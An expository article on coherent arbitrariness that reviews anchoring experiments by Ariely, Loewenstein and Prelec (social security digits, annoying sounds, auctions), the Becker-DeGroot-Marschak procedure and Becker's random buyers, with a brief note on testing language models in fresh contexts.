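# Coherent arbitrariness: orderly valuations set by irrelevant numbers, in people and in language models

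## Anchors, prices and the difference between level and structure

Coherent arbitrariness is a pattern in which an irrelevant influence sets the absolute size of the values people put on things, while the relations between those values stay orderly. The name comes from a 2003 paper, *Coherent Arbitrariness*, in which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that business students whose social security numbers ended in high digits offered 56 dollars on average for a cordless keyboard, while students with low digits offered 16. The digits carry no information about keyboards, so if each student had already had a settled value for the keyboard, the two groups should have offered about the same. Yet nearly all the students priced the keyboard above a trackball. Economists usually read that kind of order as a sign of stable preferences, but stable preferences would not produce a price level that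 depended on the digits.

### Anchoring

An anchor is a number that a person or language model encounters before giving a numerical answer, and that may pull the answer towards it. The best-known demonstration, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), used a factual question. The two psychologists spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10, and 45 in the group that received 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

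Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number at hand and adjust too little. People can also produce the starting number themselves. High school students with five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while the median was 512 for students who saw the same product written from 1 upwards. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably each group multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

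The United Nations question has a right answer, so an anchored estimate is a factual error. An anchored price is harder to classify, because it could only be wrong about what the person wants.

Researchers ask for such prices in two forms. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person says they would pay to get something. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person says they would take to give something up or endure something, such as a minute of unpleasant noise.

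### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

Buyers have reason to understate the most they would pay, and sellers have reason to overstate the least they would accept. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure meant to remove those reasons. Berry et al. (2011), who used it to study demand for a ceramic water filter, describe the buyer's version. The buyer states the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at or below her stated price, she buys the item at the drawn price. If it is higher, there is no sale.

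Schilbach (2020) explains to economics students at MIT, in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, that the price a buyer states determines whether she buys but not how much she pays. Suppose an item is worth exactly 20 dollars to her. The table shows her gain, 20 dollars minus what she pays, for three stated prices and four possible draws.

| Stated price | Draw of 8 | Draw of 15 | Draw of 25 | Draw of 35 |
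|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (too low) | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 (true value) | +12 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 (too high) | +12 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

If she understates her value, she may miss the chance to buy at 15 dollars, which she would have liked to do. If she overstates it, she may have to pay 25 dollars for something worth 20 to her. Whatever price is drawn, she does at least as well by stating her true value as by giving any other answer.

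A small misstatement costs little, however. If every price from 0 to 40 dollars is equally likely and the true value is 20 dollars, stating *b* costs (*b* − 20)²/80 dollars on average, which is 1.25 dollars for a statement of 30 and five cents for a statement of 22.

For WTA, the seller receives the drawn price if it is above her stated minimum, and otherwise there is no sale. Instead of asking for a single price, some experimenters have participants mark "buy" or "not buy" beside each price on a list, then pick one line at random and carry out that choice.

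All of this assumes that the person has a true value that stays fixed while she answers. The procedure gives her a reason to report whatever value she has at that moment, but it cannot show that she had that value before she was asked, or that a different question would have produced the same one. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* discusses a growing body of experiments in which stated WTP changes with the range and likelihood of the possible prices, which should not matter if true values are fixed. One explanation is that the procedure itself briefly changes preferences. The paper instead proposes that people must make an effort to find out what they prefer, and that the price distribution changes how much effort is worth making.

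The argument also depends on how people treat gambles, because stating a price turns a purchase into a gamble over prices. *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and generalized utility theories* (Keller, Segal and Wang, 1993) cites a proof by Karni and Safra that, when the item on sale is itself a lottery, the procedure reveals the lottery's true cash value only if the person satisfies the independence axiom. This axiom requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses the preference between them.

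Some people also misunderstand the rules. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott (2012) had participants price a card that they could exchange for 2 dollars in cash. The procedure failed to recover this known value, and Cason and Plott traced the failure to participants who had mistaken the procedure for a different kind of game. Such confusion is a good reason to distrust any single price from the procedure. It explains a gap between people with high and low digits less well, since it should be about equally common in both groups. Confusion could produce the gap only if the confused participants relied on the anchor.

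### What a shift in level can leave intact

Let *v*(*x*, *a*) be the value a person states for item *x* after seeing anchor *a*. The level of a valuation is its absolute size, such as 16 or 56 dollars for a keyboard. Structure means the relations between valuations: their order, differences or ratios. An anchor can change the level and preserve some of these relations, and which ones it preserves depends on the form of the shift.

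In an additive shift, *v*(*x*, *a*) = *c*(*a*) + *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) depends only on the item. Changing the anchor adds the same number of dollars to every price. In a multiplicative shift, *v*(*x*, *a*) = *m*(*a*) *f*(*x*), with *m*(*a*) positive, and changing the anchor scales every price by the same factor. In the most general case, *v*(*x*, *a*) = *g*ₐ(*f*(*x*)), where *g*ₐ can be any strictly increasing function and can differ between anchors, so only the order of the prices is guaranteed to stay the same when the anchor changes.

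Take a mug and a lamp, which a person prices at 10 and 20 dollars after a low anchor. The high anchor might change those prices in any of these ways:

| Form of the shift | Mug and lamp after the high anchor | Order | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (15 dollars more) | 25 and 35 | kept | kept at 10 | falls from 2 to 1.4 |
| Multiplicative (2.5 times) | 25 and 50 | kept | rises from 10 to 25 | kept at 2 |
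| Order only | 25 and 28 | kept | falls from 10 to 3 | falls from 2 to 1.12 |

The mug goes from 10 to 25 dollars in every row, so an experiment with one item could not distinguish the forms. Differences and ratios cannot both stay the same when the level changes. If the lamp still costs 10 dollars more than the mug and also twice as much, the mug must still cost 10 dollars, so the level has not changed. Researchers who report that "relative" valuations stayed the same therefore need to say which relation they mean.

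The simplest version of insufficient adjustment predicts the additive form. Suppose a person starts at the anchor *a* and always covers the same fraction *k* of the distance to *f*(*x*). The answer is *a* + *k*(*f*(*x*) − *a*), which rearranges to (1 − *k*)*a* + *k f*(*x*), a term for the anchor plus a term for the item. Two groups with different anchors would then give the same differences between items but different ratios. Tversky and Kahneman did not commit to a constant fraction, so this is only one way to make their idea precise.

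### Why dollars are not like degrees

An arbitrary zero or unit is often harmless. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without making them less useful. Mineral hardness is an ordinal scale, so its numbers can be changed in any way that keeps their order. Centigrade and Fahrenheit are interval scales, which convert into one another by a rule of the form *ax* + *b*, so both the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Length is a ratio scale with a fixed zero, so inches convert to feet by multiplication alone.

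The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Economists assign a number to each option so that the person chooses the option with the higher number. Adding 100 to all the numbers, or doubling them, doesn't change which option has the higher number, so the choices stay the same. The units of a 0 to 10 rating scale are also arbitrary, but ratings can still help predict choices. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, found in two experiments that such ratings predicted choices better than dollar prices did.

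Dollar prices don't have this freedom, because dollars trade against other goods. Someone who would pay 56 dollars for a keyboard would rather have it than a dinner that costs 30, while someone who would pay only 16 would rather have the dinner. The dollar scale is fixed because getting nothing is worth 0 dollars and getting a dollar bill is worth 1. An anchor that multiplies the prices of keyboards and trackballs by the same factor preserves their order and ratio, but it changes how both rank against dinners, books and cash. A change of level within a small set of goods is therefore a change of order in a larger one, provided the person would act on the stated price.

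In research on the senses, when listeners assign numbers to the loudness of tones without a reference tone, the numbers vary enormously between listeners, but the ratios are fairly stable. Daniel Kahneman and his co-workers had observed that willingness to pay is also measured on an open-ended scale, on which people might pick their own unit. Ariely and colleagues replied that no one arrives at a laboratory knowing what 100 points of loudness are, but people should know what a dollar buys in other small pleasures. They conceded that the results would have been "predictable and uninteresting" if they had asked for "points".

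The reply concerns what people ought to know about dollars. Whether they use that knowledge when they price an unfamiliar item is an empirical question. Narens (1981) makes the general point that assuming a type of scale means assuming something empirical about what it measures.

### Constructed preferences and fresh contexts

One explanation for movable prices is that the person had no price in mind beforehand. A constructed preference is formed when a question is asked, rather than already held and then reported. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, introduces the idea with an old story about three baseball umpires, the last of whom says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them". Schilbach's example is that most people have no ready figure for how much more a 30-inch monitor is worth to them than a 24-inch one.

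Slovic's main evidence comes from gambles. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, one bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87 percent set a higher selling price on the riskier one. This violates procedure invariance, the requirement that choosing and pricing reveal the same preference. Slovic attributes the reversal partly to anchoring, in which people pricing an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little.

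Constructed preferences do not always last. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences which had shifted while people made a decision returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Ariely and colleagues suspected that constructed prices last longer. On their account, a person who has agreed to pay 25 dollars for an ordinary wine will remember that price and value a rare wine at more than 25. Her prices are then in order because she keeps them consistent with her earlier answers, so the order is not evidence that she had those prices in mind beforehand.

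This is difficult to test within one person, because people cannot forget their earlier answers on request. Researchers can instead give each item to a different group, and much of the structure may then disappear. *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a survey in which separate groups stated what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year from drowning in oil ponds. The averages were 80, 78 and 88 dollars. In experiments where one person judges several quantities in turn, the quantity does affect the answers.

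This separation is easier with a language model. The model's answer depends on its trained parameters and the text in its context, which normally includes the conversation so far. If a researcher asks it to price a mug and then a lamp in one conversation, the mug's price is in the context when the model prices the lamp. A fresh context is a new conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier answers. If the prices remain orderly when the researcher asks for each one in a fresh context, that order cannot come from the model matching its earlier answers, though it may still come from prices in the training data.

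Fresh contexts also let a researcher give the same model both anchors, many times each, without either set of answers affecting the other. A person who has seen the low anchor cannot then see the high one as if for the first time, so *v*(*x*, low) and *v*(*x*, high) usually come from different people, and researchers can compare only group averages.

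## The social security number experiment

The keyboard prices of 16 and 56 dollars come from the first meeting of a market research course at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Ariely and colleagues showed the 55 MBA students six products: a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, an average wine, a rare wine, a book on design and a box of Belgian chocolates. They described each product briefly without mentioning its price. The products' average shop price was about 70 dollars.

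Each student answered two questions about every product. The first was whether she would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, so a student whose number ended in 23 said yes or no to 23 dollars. She then stated her WTP. A random device determined which answer counted. If it was the first, a student who had said yes bought the product at that price. If it was the second, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure determined whether she bought it. Nobody could buy more than one product, but the students knew that either answer might cost them money.

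Ariely later described the class in HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*. The students wrote their digits at the top of a form and again, as a price, beside each of the six products. They answered yes or no to whether they would pay that price for each product before they wrote down any maximum price. When Ariely asked whether the digits had influenced their offers, they dismissed the idea. In his account, unlike the 2003 paper's, the highest bidder for each product paid and took it home. If winners paid what they bid, everyone had a reason to bid low, but that reason would have been the same for students with high and low digits, so it does not explain a gap between them.

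### What the students offered

The table gives mean WTP in dollars for five groups of 11 students, sorted by their digits.

| Product | Lowest digits | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest digits | Highest ÷ lowest | Correlation with digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trackball | 8.64 | 11.82 | 13.45 | 21.18 | 26.18 | 3.0 | .415 |
| Keyboard | 16.09 | 26.82 | 29.27 | 34.55 | 55.64 | 3.5 | .516 |
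| Average wine | 8.64 | 14.45 | 12.55 | 15.45 | 27.91 | 3.2 | .328 |
| Rare wine | 11.73 | 22.45 | 18.09 | 24.55 | 37.55 | 3.2 | .328 |
| Design book | 12.82 | 16.18 | 15.82 | 19.27 | 30.00 | 2.3 | .319 |
| Chocolates | 9.55 | 10.64 | 12.45 | 13.27 | 20.64 | 2.2 | .419 |

The group with the highest digits offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as the group with the lowest. (Ariely later described these students as bidding "216 to 346 percent higher", but 3.46 times as much is 246 percent higher.) However, offers for both wines and the book were slightly lower in the third group than in the second.

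The ratios compare only 22 people. When all 55 students are split at the median, the half with higher digits offered between 57 and 107 percent more, depending on the product. All six correlations were statistically significant, the weakest at *p* = .017. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in prices that is associated with the digits. That share was about 27 percent for the keyboard and 10 percent for the book, so most of the variation between students had other sources.

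The correlations are also not very precise, because the class had only 55 students. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .29 to .69 for the keyboard and from about .06 to .54 for the book. The six results are not independent, because the same students priced everything. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis later tried the same manipulation on common market goods and found only very weak effects, which they reported in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*.

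### Order within pairs and across categories

In every group, the mean price was higher for the keyboard than for the trackball, and higher for the rare wine than for the average wine. More than 95 percent of individual students ranked these pairs the same way, which leaves at most two exceptions per pair. The group means also allow a rough check on differences and ratios.

| Relation between mean prices | Lowest digits | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest digits |
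|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard minus trackball | 7.45 | 15.00 | 15.82 | 13.37 | 29.46 |
| Keyboard ÷ trackball | 1.86 | 2.27 | 2.18 | 1.63 | 2.13 |
| Rare wine minus average wine | 3.09 | 8.00 | 5.54 | 9.10 | 9.64 |
| Rare wine ÷ average wine | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.44 | 1.59 | 1.35 |

From the lowest digits to the highest, the difference in valuation between the keyboard and the trackball roughly quadruples, and the difference between the wines triples. The ratio within each pair fluctuates without a trend, so the shift within pairs looks more multiplicative than additive. This counts against the simplest version of insufficient adjustment, which predicts that higher digits add the same amount to every product. They added about 40 dollars to the keyboard and 11 to the chocolates.

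The order of products from different categories is less stable. The lowest group values the chocolates more than the trackball (9.55 against 8.64 dollars), but the highest group values them less (20.64 against 26.18). The book is valued more than the rare wine in the lowest group and less in the other four. Of the 13 pairs that cross categories, such as a wine and a book, eight keep the same order in all five groups. These include the four pairs with the keyboard, which every group values most.

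Some of these reversals are probably noise. In the lowest group, 11 students offered a total of 105 dollars for the chocolates and 95 for the trackball, so one student who especially liked chocolate could have produced the whole gap. The groups also contain different students, whose tastes may differ. Still, the table gives no reason to think that the anchor left all relative valuations unchanged. Ariely and colleagues claimed only that the students knew the order within wines and within computer accessories. They suspected that valuations are consistent only among similar goods, so a student's price for a wine might have little effect on whether she would trade it for a different kind of good.

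### A range of acceptable prices

To explain the pattern, Ariely and colleagues suppose that a student has a range of acceptable prices for each product rather than an exact price. She refuses any price above the range and accepts any price below it. Inside the range, her preferences don't determine her answer. She has to give one anyway, so she picks yes or no somehow and then treats that answer as a precedent.

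In the paper's example, a student whose number ends in 25 starts with a price range of 5 to 30 dollars for the average wine and 10 to 50 dollars for the rare one, so she could say yes or no to either bottle at 25 dollars. If she says yes to the average wine, she must also say yes to the rare one, and her maximum prices for both must be above 25 dollars, with a higher maximum for the rare wine. If she says no to the average wine, her maximum price for it must be below 25 dollars, but she could still say yes or no to the rare one.

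In the example, she already knows which wine is better, so it explains how the level of her prices could be arbitrary but not how she ranked the wines. A student with no interest in wine or computers could have ranked both pairs of products correctly from their descriptions. According to Ariely's later account, Drazen Prelec told the class that a wine magazine had given one wine 86 points and the other 92. The cordless keyboard came with a mouse, while the product it was compared with was only a pointing device.

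The range account alone does not imply that higher digits lead to higher prices. That depends on how often students say yes to a price inside the range, which Ariely and colleagues leave open. For example, the average wine has a range of 5 to 30 dollars, and we can suppose that each student's final price falls in the middle of the part of the range that remains after her first answer.

| Price in the first question | Final price after yes | Final price after no | Average if half say yes at either price | Average if yes becomes less likely as the price rises |
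|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.00 | 7.50 | 13.75 | 17.50 (80 percent say yes) |
| 25 | 27.50 | 15.00 | 21.25 | 17.50 (20 percent say yes) |

If students are equally likely to accept 10 and 25 dollars, raising the anchor by 15 dollars raises the average price by 7.50. In the last column, the chance of accepting falls linearly from 100% at 5 dollars to zero at 30, and the anchor has no effect on the average, because more students accept the lower anchor and this exactly offsets the lower prices that follow. The account therefore produces anchoring only if students inside their range respond less to the price than they do in the last column.

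The offers of students with high digits are harder to explain on the range account. According to Ariely's later description, the top group had digits between 80 and 99. These 11 students offered a mean of 27.91 dollars for the average wine, or 307 dollars in total. Anyone who accepted the wine at 80 dollars or more and then stated a consistent maximum added at least 80 dollars to that total, so at most three students did this. The other eight or more presumably refused because the price was above their range. A student who would never have paid more than 30 dollars learns nothing about what to offer by refusing 90. On the range account, these students should therefore have offered about as much as students with low digits did.

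Perhaps some of the 11 students accepted the price set by their number. If three of them offered 80 dollars each, the remaining eight offered 8.38 dollars on average, close to the 8.64 dollars of the lowest group. But it is equally possible that all 11 refused and the number still raised their offers. In that case, something other than the range raised them, such as the insufficient adjustment that Tversky and Kahneman proposed. The group means are consistent with both explanations, and Ariely and colleagues did not commit to a particular mechanism for anchoring.

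### One anchor for all six products

Ariely and colleagues' broader hypothesis, imprinting, is that a first, partly arbitrary valuation becomes fixed and guides later ones. The classroom experiment cannot test this well, because each student saw the same anchor before every product. An anchor that acted on each price separately would produce orderly prices even if no answer influenced another.

Suppose that students with low digits offer a fifth of their guess at a product's shop price, and students with high digits offer three-fifths. If they guess 90 dollars for the keyboard and 45 for the trackball, the first group offers 18 and 9 dollars and the second offers 54 and 27. These figures are close to the students' actual offers, and both groups offer twice as much for the keyboard as for the trackball. Yet a student following this rule wouldn't need to remember any of her earlier answers.

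The students' prices may also have been consistent because all six products were on the same form. A student could have compared the keyboard and trackball directly and chosen their prices together, in which case neither price would have been a first valuation that determined the other.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the anchor before the first product only, or by showing a different anchor before each one. If a first valuation guides the rest, the first anchor should still affect the last price. Ariely and colleagues used both designs in their later experiments with annoying sounds.

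### Becker's random buyers

The 2003 paper also cites an older argument, from the economist Gary Becker (not the Becker of the pricing procedure), that orderly demand is weak evidence of orderly preferences. *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation of Becker's 1962 article, describes "impulsive" households that have no preferences and pick at random among the combinations of goods they can afford. A large group of such households still buys less of a good when its price rises.

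The reason is arithmetic, which *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) illustrates with a grocery budget. When onions become more expensive, the same money buys fewer of them, so even a random basket will contain fewer onions on average. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, sets out the algebra. A buyer with income *I* spends a random share *α* on other goods and the rest on a good with price *p*, so she gets (1 − *α*)*I*/*p* units of it. If every share is equally likely, the average share is one half and the average purchase is *I*/(2*p*). With an income of 100, that is 50 units at a price of 1, 25 at a price of 2, and 12.5 at a price of 4.

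Peck simulated such buyers in a spreadsheet and got averages of 42.6, 22.7 and 14.5 units at those prices. Individual buyers were much less orderly than the averages. One bought 42 units at a price of 2 and only 23 when the price fell to 1. Of the 14 buyers whose purchases Peck lists, eight bought less at least once after the price fell.

A price rise also makes buyers poorer, but this doesn't fully explain why they buy less. Becker considered buyers who receive enough extra income to afford the old average purchase at the new price. When the price rises from 2 to 4, income must rise from 100 to 150 to keep the old average of 25 units affordable. Random buyers then purchase an average of 150/8, or 18.75 units, so demand still falls. This stricter result requires a reasonably large group. In Peck's simulation, a group of ten buyers bought more on average at 4 than at 2, while a group of 50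 bought less.

Becker's other households were "inert" and kept buying what they had bought before. After a price rise, those that had bought the most of that good can no longer afford their old purchases, even with the extra income. When they cut back, average demand usually falls. Becker concluded that the main evidence that households act "as if" they were rational equally supports the claim that they act "as if" they were irrational (quoted in Murray, 2024, *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*).

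Becker thought this made economic theory safer, because its predictions about markets could hold even if individuals turned out to be irrational. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* draws the opposite lesson, that prices and quantities no longer reveal how well off people are. Ariely and colleagues use the argument similarly. They point out that if stable values lie behind prices, demand must slope downward, but downward-sloping demand does not prove that such values exist.

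Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that random buyers can respond to prices, but that their behavior doesn't explain where prices come from. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) answers with a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder, who programmed robot traders to make random bids and offers within a budget. After a few rounds, the robots traded at prices close to those of human traders.

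The classroom experiment resembles Becker's case only loosely. Becker's order exists in the average of many people, whereas nearly every student ranked the items in order. If the students had written random prices, each would have had an even chance of ranking a given pair correctly, and about 14 of the 55 would have ranked both pairs correctly, but at least 51 did. A shared budget did not force that order either, since students could state a higher price for the rare wine without stating a lower one for the keyboard. Orderly demand can arise without preferences, as it does among Becker's buyers, but the students must have had some way of telling which keyboard set or wine was better, even if they only read it off the descriptions.

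Researchers can use the same difference between individuals and averages to test for random choice. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments on individual demand that used Becker's random buyers as the alternative to rational choice.

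## The annoying sound experiments

A student who offers 28 dollars for a bottle of wine may not know how it tastes or what it sells for, and she may be considering reselling it. Any of these uncertainties could make her rely on a number that happens to be in front of her. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) raise this objection to their own classroom experiment. They write that a stronger test needed an experience that people could sample beforehand and could not trade. Most of the 2003 paper is therefore about unpleasant noise. Participants heard a sample through headphones and then stated their WTA, the least money they would accept to hear the noise again.

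Noise had other advantages. It has no market price, so participants could not rely on remembered prices. Plausible payments for listening to it run from a few cents to a few dollars, like the stakes in everyday shopping. The experimenters could also play the same sound many times, because earlier research had found that people's sensitivity to annoying sounds changes little with repetition.

The choice of noise is also relevant to how similar two experiences must be for the valuation of one to guide the valuation of the other. Under the imprinting hypothesis, a first valuation guides only later ones "of a similar kind". If all pleasures and discomforts counted as similar, an adult would have made enough choices to have a steady price for avoiding a minute of discomfort, and an anchor should have little effect. If only closely related experiences count, someone who has never been paid to listen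 to a scream has no earlier valuation to guide her, so an anchor could influence her price.

### Ten cents or fifty

The 132 participants in Experiment 2 were mostly undergraduates and MBA students at MIT, with a few recruiters from investment banks. They all listened to 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream that resembled a broadcast warning signal. One group had to say whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents. A second group answered the same question about 50 cents, and a third group saw no price.

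Nine rounds with real money followed. The sound lasted 10, 30 or 60 seconds, in rising order for some participants and falling order for others, and each participant went through the sequence three times. In every round the participant stated her WTA under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, so she heard the sound only if the computer's random price was above hers. The random prices ranged from 5 to 100 cents, with low ones more likely, and everyone saw the same distribution. She also had to say whether she would listen for 5 cents less and for 5 cents more than her price, and to reconsider if her answers were inconsistent with it.

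The mean willingness to accept (WTA) was 39.82 cents in the low-anchor group, 59.60 cents in the high-anchor group and 43.87 cents in the group without an anchor. The high-anchor group listened to 2.8 of the nine sounds on average and earned $1.53, while the low-anchor group listened to 4.5 and earned $2.16.

Insufficient adjustment has trouble explaining the comparison with the third group. Fifty cents is close to what people asked without any anchor, so starting there and adjusting too little should have changed their prices by a few cents at most, but it raised them by 16 cents. Ten cents is much further away and lowered them by only 4 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant. The range account could explain the weak effect of 10 cents if most people refused it as too low to consider, since such a refusal sets no precedent. But in Experiment 5, 55 percent of participants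 accepted 10 cents for 30 seconds of a noise.

Prices fell from the first sequence to the second, but the gap between the anchor groups did not narrow significantly over the nine rounds. It is not obvious what would have narrowed it, since participants never saw anyone else's price. Someone who asked for 60 cents and did not get to hear the sound also had no way to learn that 40 would have been enough. People in the high-anchor group heard fewer sounds, so they had fewer chances to notice that a payment was more than they needed.

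Within each group, prices followed duration closely. The average prices across all participants were 28.35 cents for 10 seconds, 48.69 for 30 and 66.25 for 60. A sound six times as long cost 2.3 times as much. Going from 10 to 30 seconds added 20 cents, and going from 30 to 60 added 18, so people may have been responding to "short, medium, long" as much as to the number of seconds.

Ariely and colleagues also calculated the ratios between each participant's prices for different durations. These ratios did not differ significantly between the three anchor groups. Like the keyboard and trackball prices, they fit a multiplicative shift better than an additive one.

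### Tenfold stakes

Two objections to Experiment 2 remained. Participants might have thought that the anchor reflected some small risk to their hearing, and a few cents might have been too little to make them think carefully. Experiment 3, with 90 MIT students, addressed both. Each student turned three digits of their social security number into a price, so that 678 became 6.78 dollars, and answered a hypothetical question about whether they would listen to the sound for 300 seconds for that amount. They then named their own price for listening for 100, 300 and 600 seconds, once each. The computer's prices were ten times those of Experiment 2.

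The 2003 paper says that students used the first three digits of their social security numbers, but Ariely and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they used the last three. The later version is probably right, because the reported digits run up to 997 and no social security number begins with a 9. Using the last three digits is also a better design, because the first three used to depend on where a person had applied for the number.

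Students with digits below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76, or 62 percent more. The difference in Experiment 2 was 50 percent, so larger stakes did not weaken the effect, although the two experiments used different anchors. Both halves of the class wanted more money for longer sounds. The anchor had a small but significant effect on how much more they asked for as duration increased, which would not happen if it only added the same amount to every price.

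### The order effect

Everyone knows that half an hour of screaming is worse than ten seconds of it. It is less clear whether people can turn that knowledge into a price before they have another price to compare it with. Experiment 3 is a good test of this because some students priced the sounds from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest.

| Duration | Shortest first | Longest first | Difference | Ratio |
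|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 3.78 dollars (first price) | 2.01 dollars (last price) | 1.77 | 1.88 |
| 300 seconds | 5.56 | 3.65 | 1.91 | 1.52 |
| 600 seconds | 7.15 (last price) | 5.16 (first price) | 1.99 | 1.39 |

Students who began with 100 seconds of noise first asked for $3.78, and students who began with 600 seconds first asked for $5.16. The second group's price was 37 percent higher for six times as much noise, which works out to less than 1 cent a second, compared with almost 4 cents for the first group.

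The last prices are very different. Students who had already priced the two longer sounds asked for only 2.01 dollars for 100 seconds, while those who had already priced the two shorter ones asked for 7.15 dollars for 600 seconds, 3.6 times as much. Ariely and colleagues explain this in two steps. A student with little idea of what to charge stays fairly close to her anchor, whichever duration comes first. After that she knows whether to raise or lower her price, so students who start with the short sound go up from their first price and those who start with the long sound go down.

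The anchors averaged 5.23 dollars for 300 seconds. Someone charging by the second at that rate would have asked for 1.74 dollars for 100 seconds and 10.46 for 600. The actual first prices, 3.78 and 5.16 dollars, were much closer together.

The difference column shows that starting with the short sound raised every average price by nearly the same amount, between 1.77 and 1.99 dollars. The dollar differences between durations were therefore nearly the same in both groups, but the ratio of the 600-second price to the 100-second price was 1.9 in one group and 2.6 in the other.

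For 300 seconds, one group asked for 5.56 dollars and the other, which got the later questions in a different order, asked for 3.65. The anchor question had been about exactly this duration, so if a student's yes or no had settled her price for it, the order should not have mattered. The price each student had just given for a different duration must also have affected her answer.

Fatigue does not explain the gap. It would presumably have made students ask for more money for the next sound after ten minutes of screaming, but they asked for less. Earlier research on annoying sounds makes it unlikely that getting used to the noise had a large effect. Because every student saw an anchor, the experiment does not show how much the order would matter without one.

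An economist would estimate the price of 500 extra seconds of noise at 1.38 dollars from people's first prices, but at 3.15 or 3.37 dollars from the prices that the same people gave one after another. The second method makes people look more than twice as sensitive to duration. Ariely and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Frederick and Fischhoff that found a similar pattern for groceries, including tuna and even toilet paper, where anyone can count the rolls. The difference in WTP between a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both.

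### An auction for noise

Many economists expect errors in individual judgment to shrink in markets. Ariely and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which trading roughly halved a different bias, the "curse of knowledge". In Experiment 4, they therefore replaced the computer's random price with an auction. The 53 MIT students worked in groups of six to eight, and the anchor was 10 cents in some groups and one dollar in others.

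In each of nine rounds, the students wrote down the payment they would need to hear a sound of 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The experimenter copied all the bids onto a board. The three lowest bidders then listened, and each received the amount of the fourth-lowest bid. As in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a student's own bid determined whether she listened but not how much she received.

| Duration | Mean bid with 10-cent anchor | Mean bid with one-dollar anchor | Difference | Ratio |
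|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 24 cents | 47 cents | 23 | 1.96 |
| 30 seconds | 38 | 132 | 94 | 3.47 |
| 60 seconds | 67 | 211 | 144 | 3.15 |

Students earned an average of 59 cents per sound with the high anchor and 8 cents with the low one. The gap in bids showed no sign of closing over the nine rounds.

Participants asked for more money to listen to longer sounds under both anchors, so the order of their valuations stayed the same, but the ratios changed. With the low anchor, they asked for 2.8 times as much for 60 seconds as for 10 seconds (67 cents versus 24). With the high anchor, they asked for 4.5 times as much (211 cents versus 47). The difference between the two durations also grew, from 43 cents to 164. Of the forms of shift set out earlier, these averages fit only the weakest, which requires only that the order be preserved.

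The ratios may have been stable in Experiment 2 but not in the auction partly because Experiment 2 had a price ceiling. The computer never drew more than 100 cents, so participants had no reason to distinguish between asking for 1.01 dollars and asking for 3, and the analysis counted every higher price as 101 cents. The auction had no such limit, and with the high anchor the mean bids for the two longer sounds went well past a dollar. The auction's high anchor was also twice as large. The figures from Experiment 2 are averages of individual ratios, while 2.8 and 4.5 are ratios of averages, which a few very high bids can distort. The auction data also come from only eight groups whose members saw one another's bids, so some of the difference could be chance.

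Within groups, bids tended to converge: their standard deviation fell over the nine rounds in seven of the eight groups and rose very slightly in the other. Students apparently learned from the bids on the board, but everyone whose bid appeared there had seen the same anchor. Someone who observed only one group would have seen a market settling on a price and could not have known that other groups were settling on different ones.

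Ariely and colleagues conclude that markets can strengthen the influence of an arbitrary number. Their design supports this only for markets in which everyone has been given the same number, because students bid only against others with the same anchor. If students with different anchors had bid against each other, those with the low anchor would probably have taken most of the sounds, and each group would have seen the other's asking prices on the board.

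Bidders in the auction also could not learn from each other's bids while a round was under way, as Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) point out in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*. In their own experiment, 316 people in Amsterdam traded bottles of wine in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers see every bid and asking price as it arrives and can respond at once. Valuations again became more alike within trading groups, and other traders had more influence in groups of eight than in pairs. But the random anchor had not affected participants' valuations before trading began, so the experiment could not show whether this kind of market removes an anchoring effect.

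### Three anchors in a row

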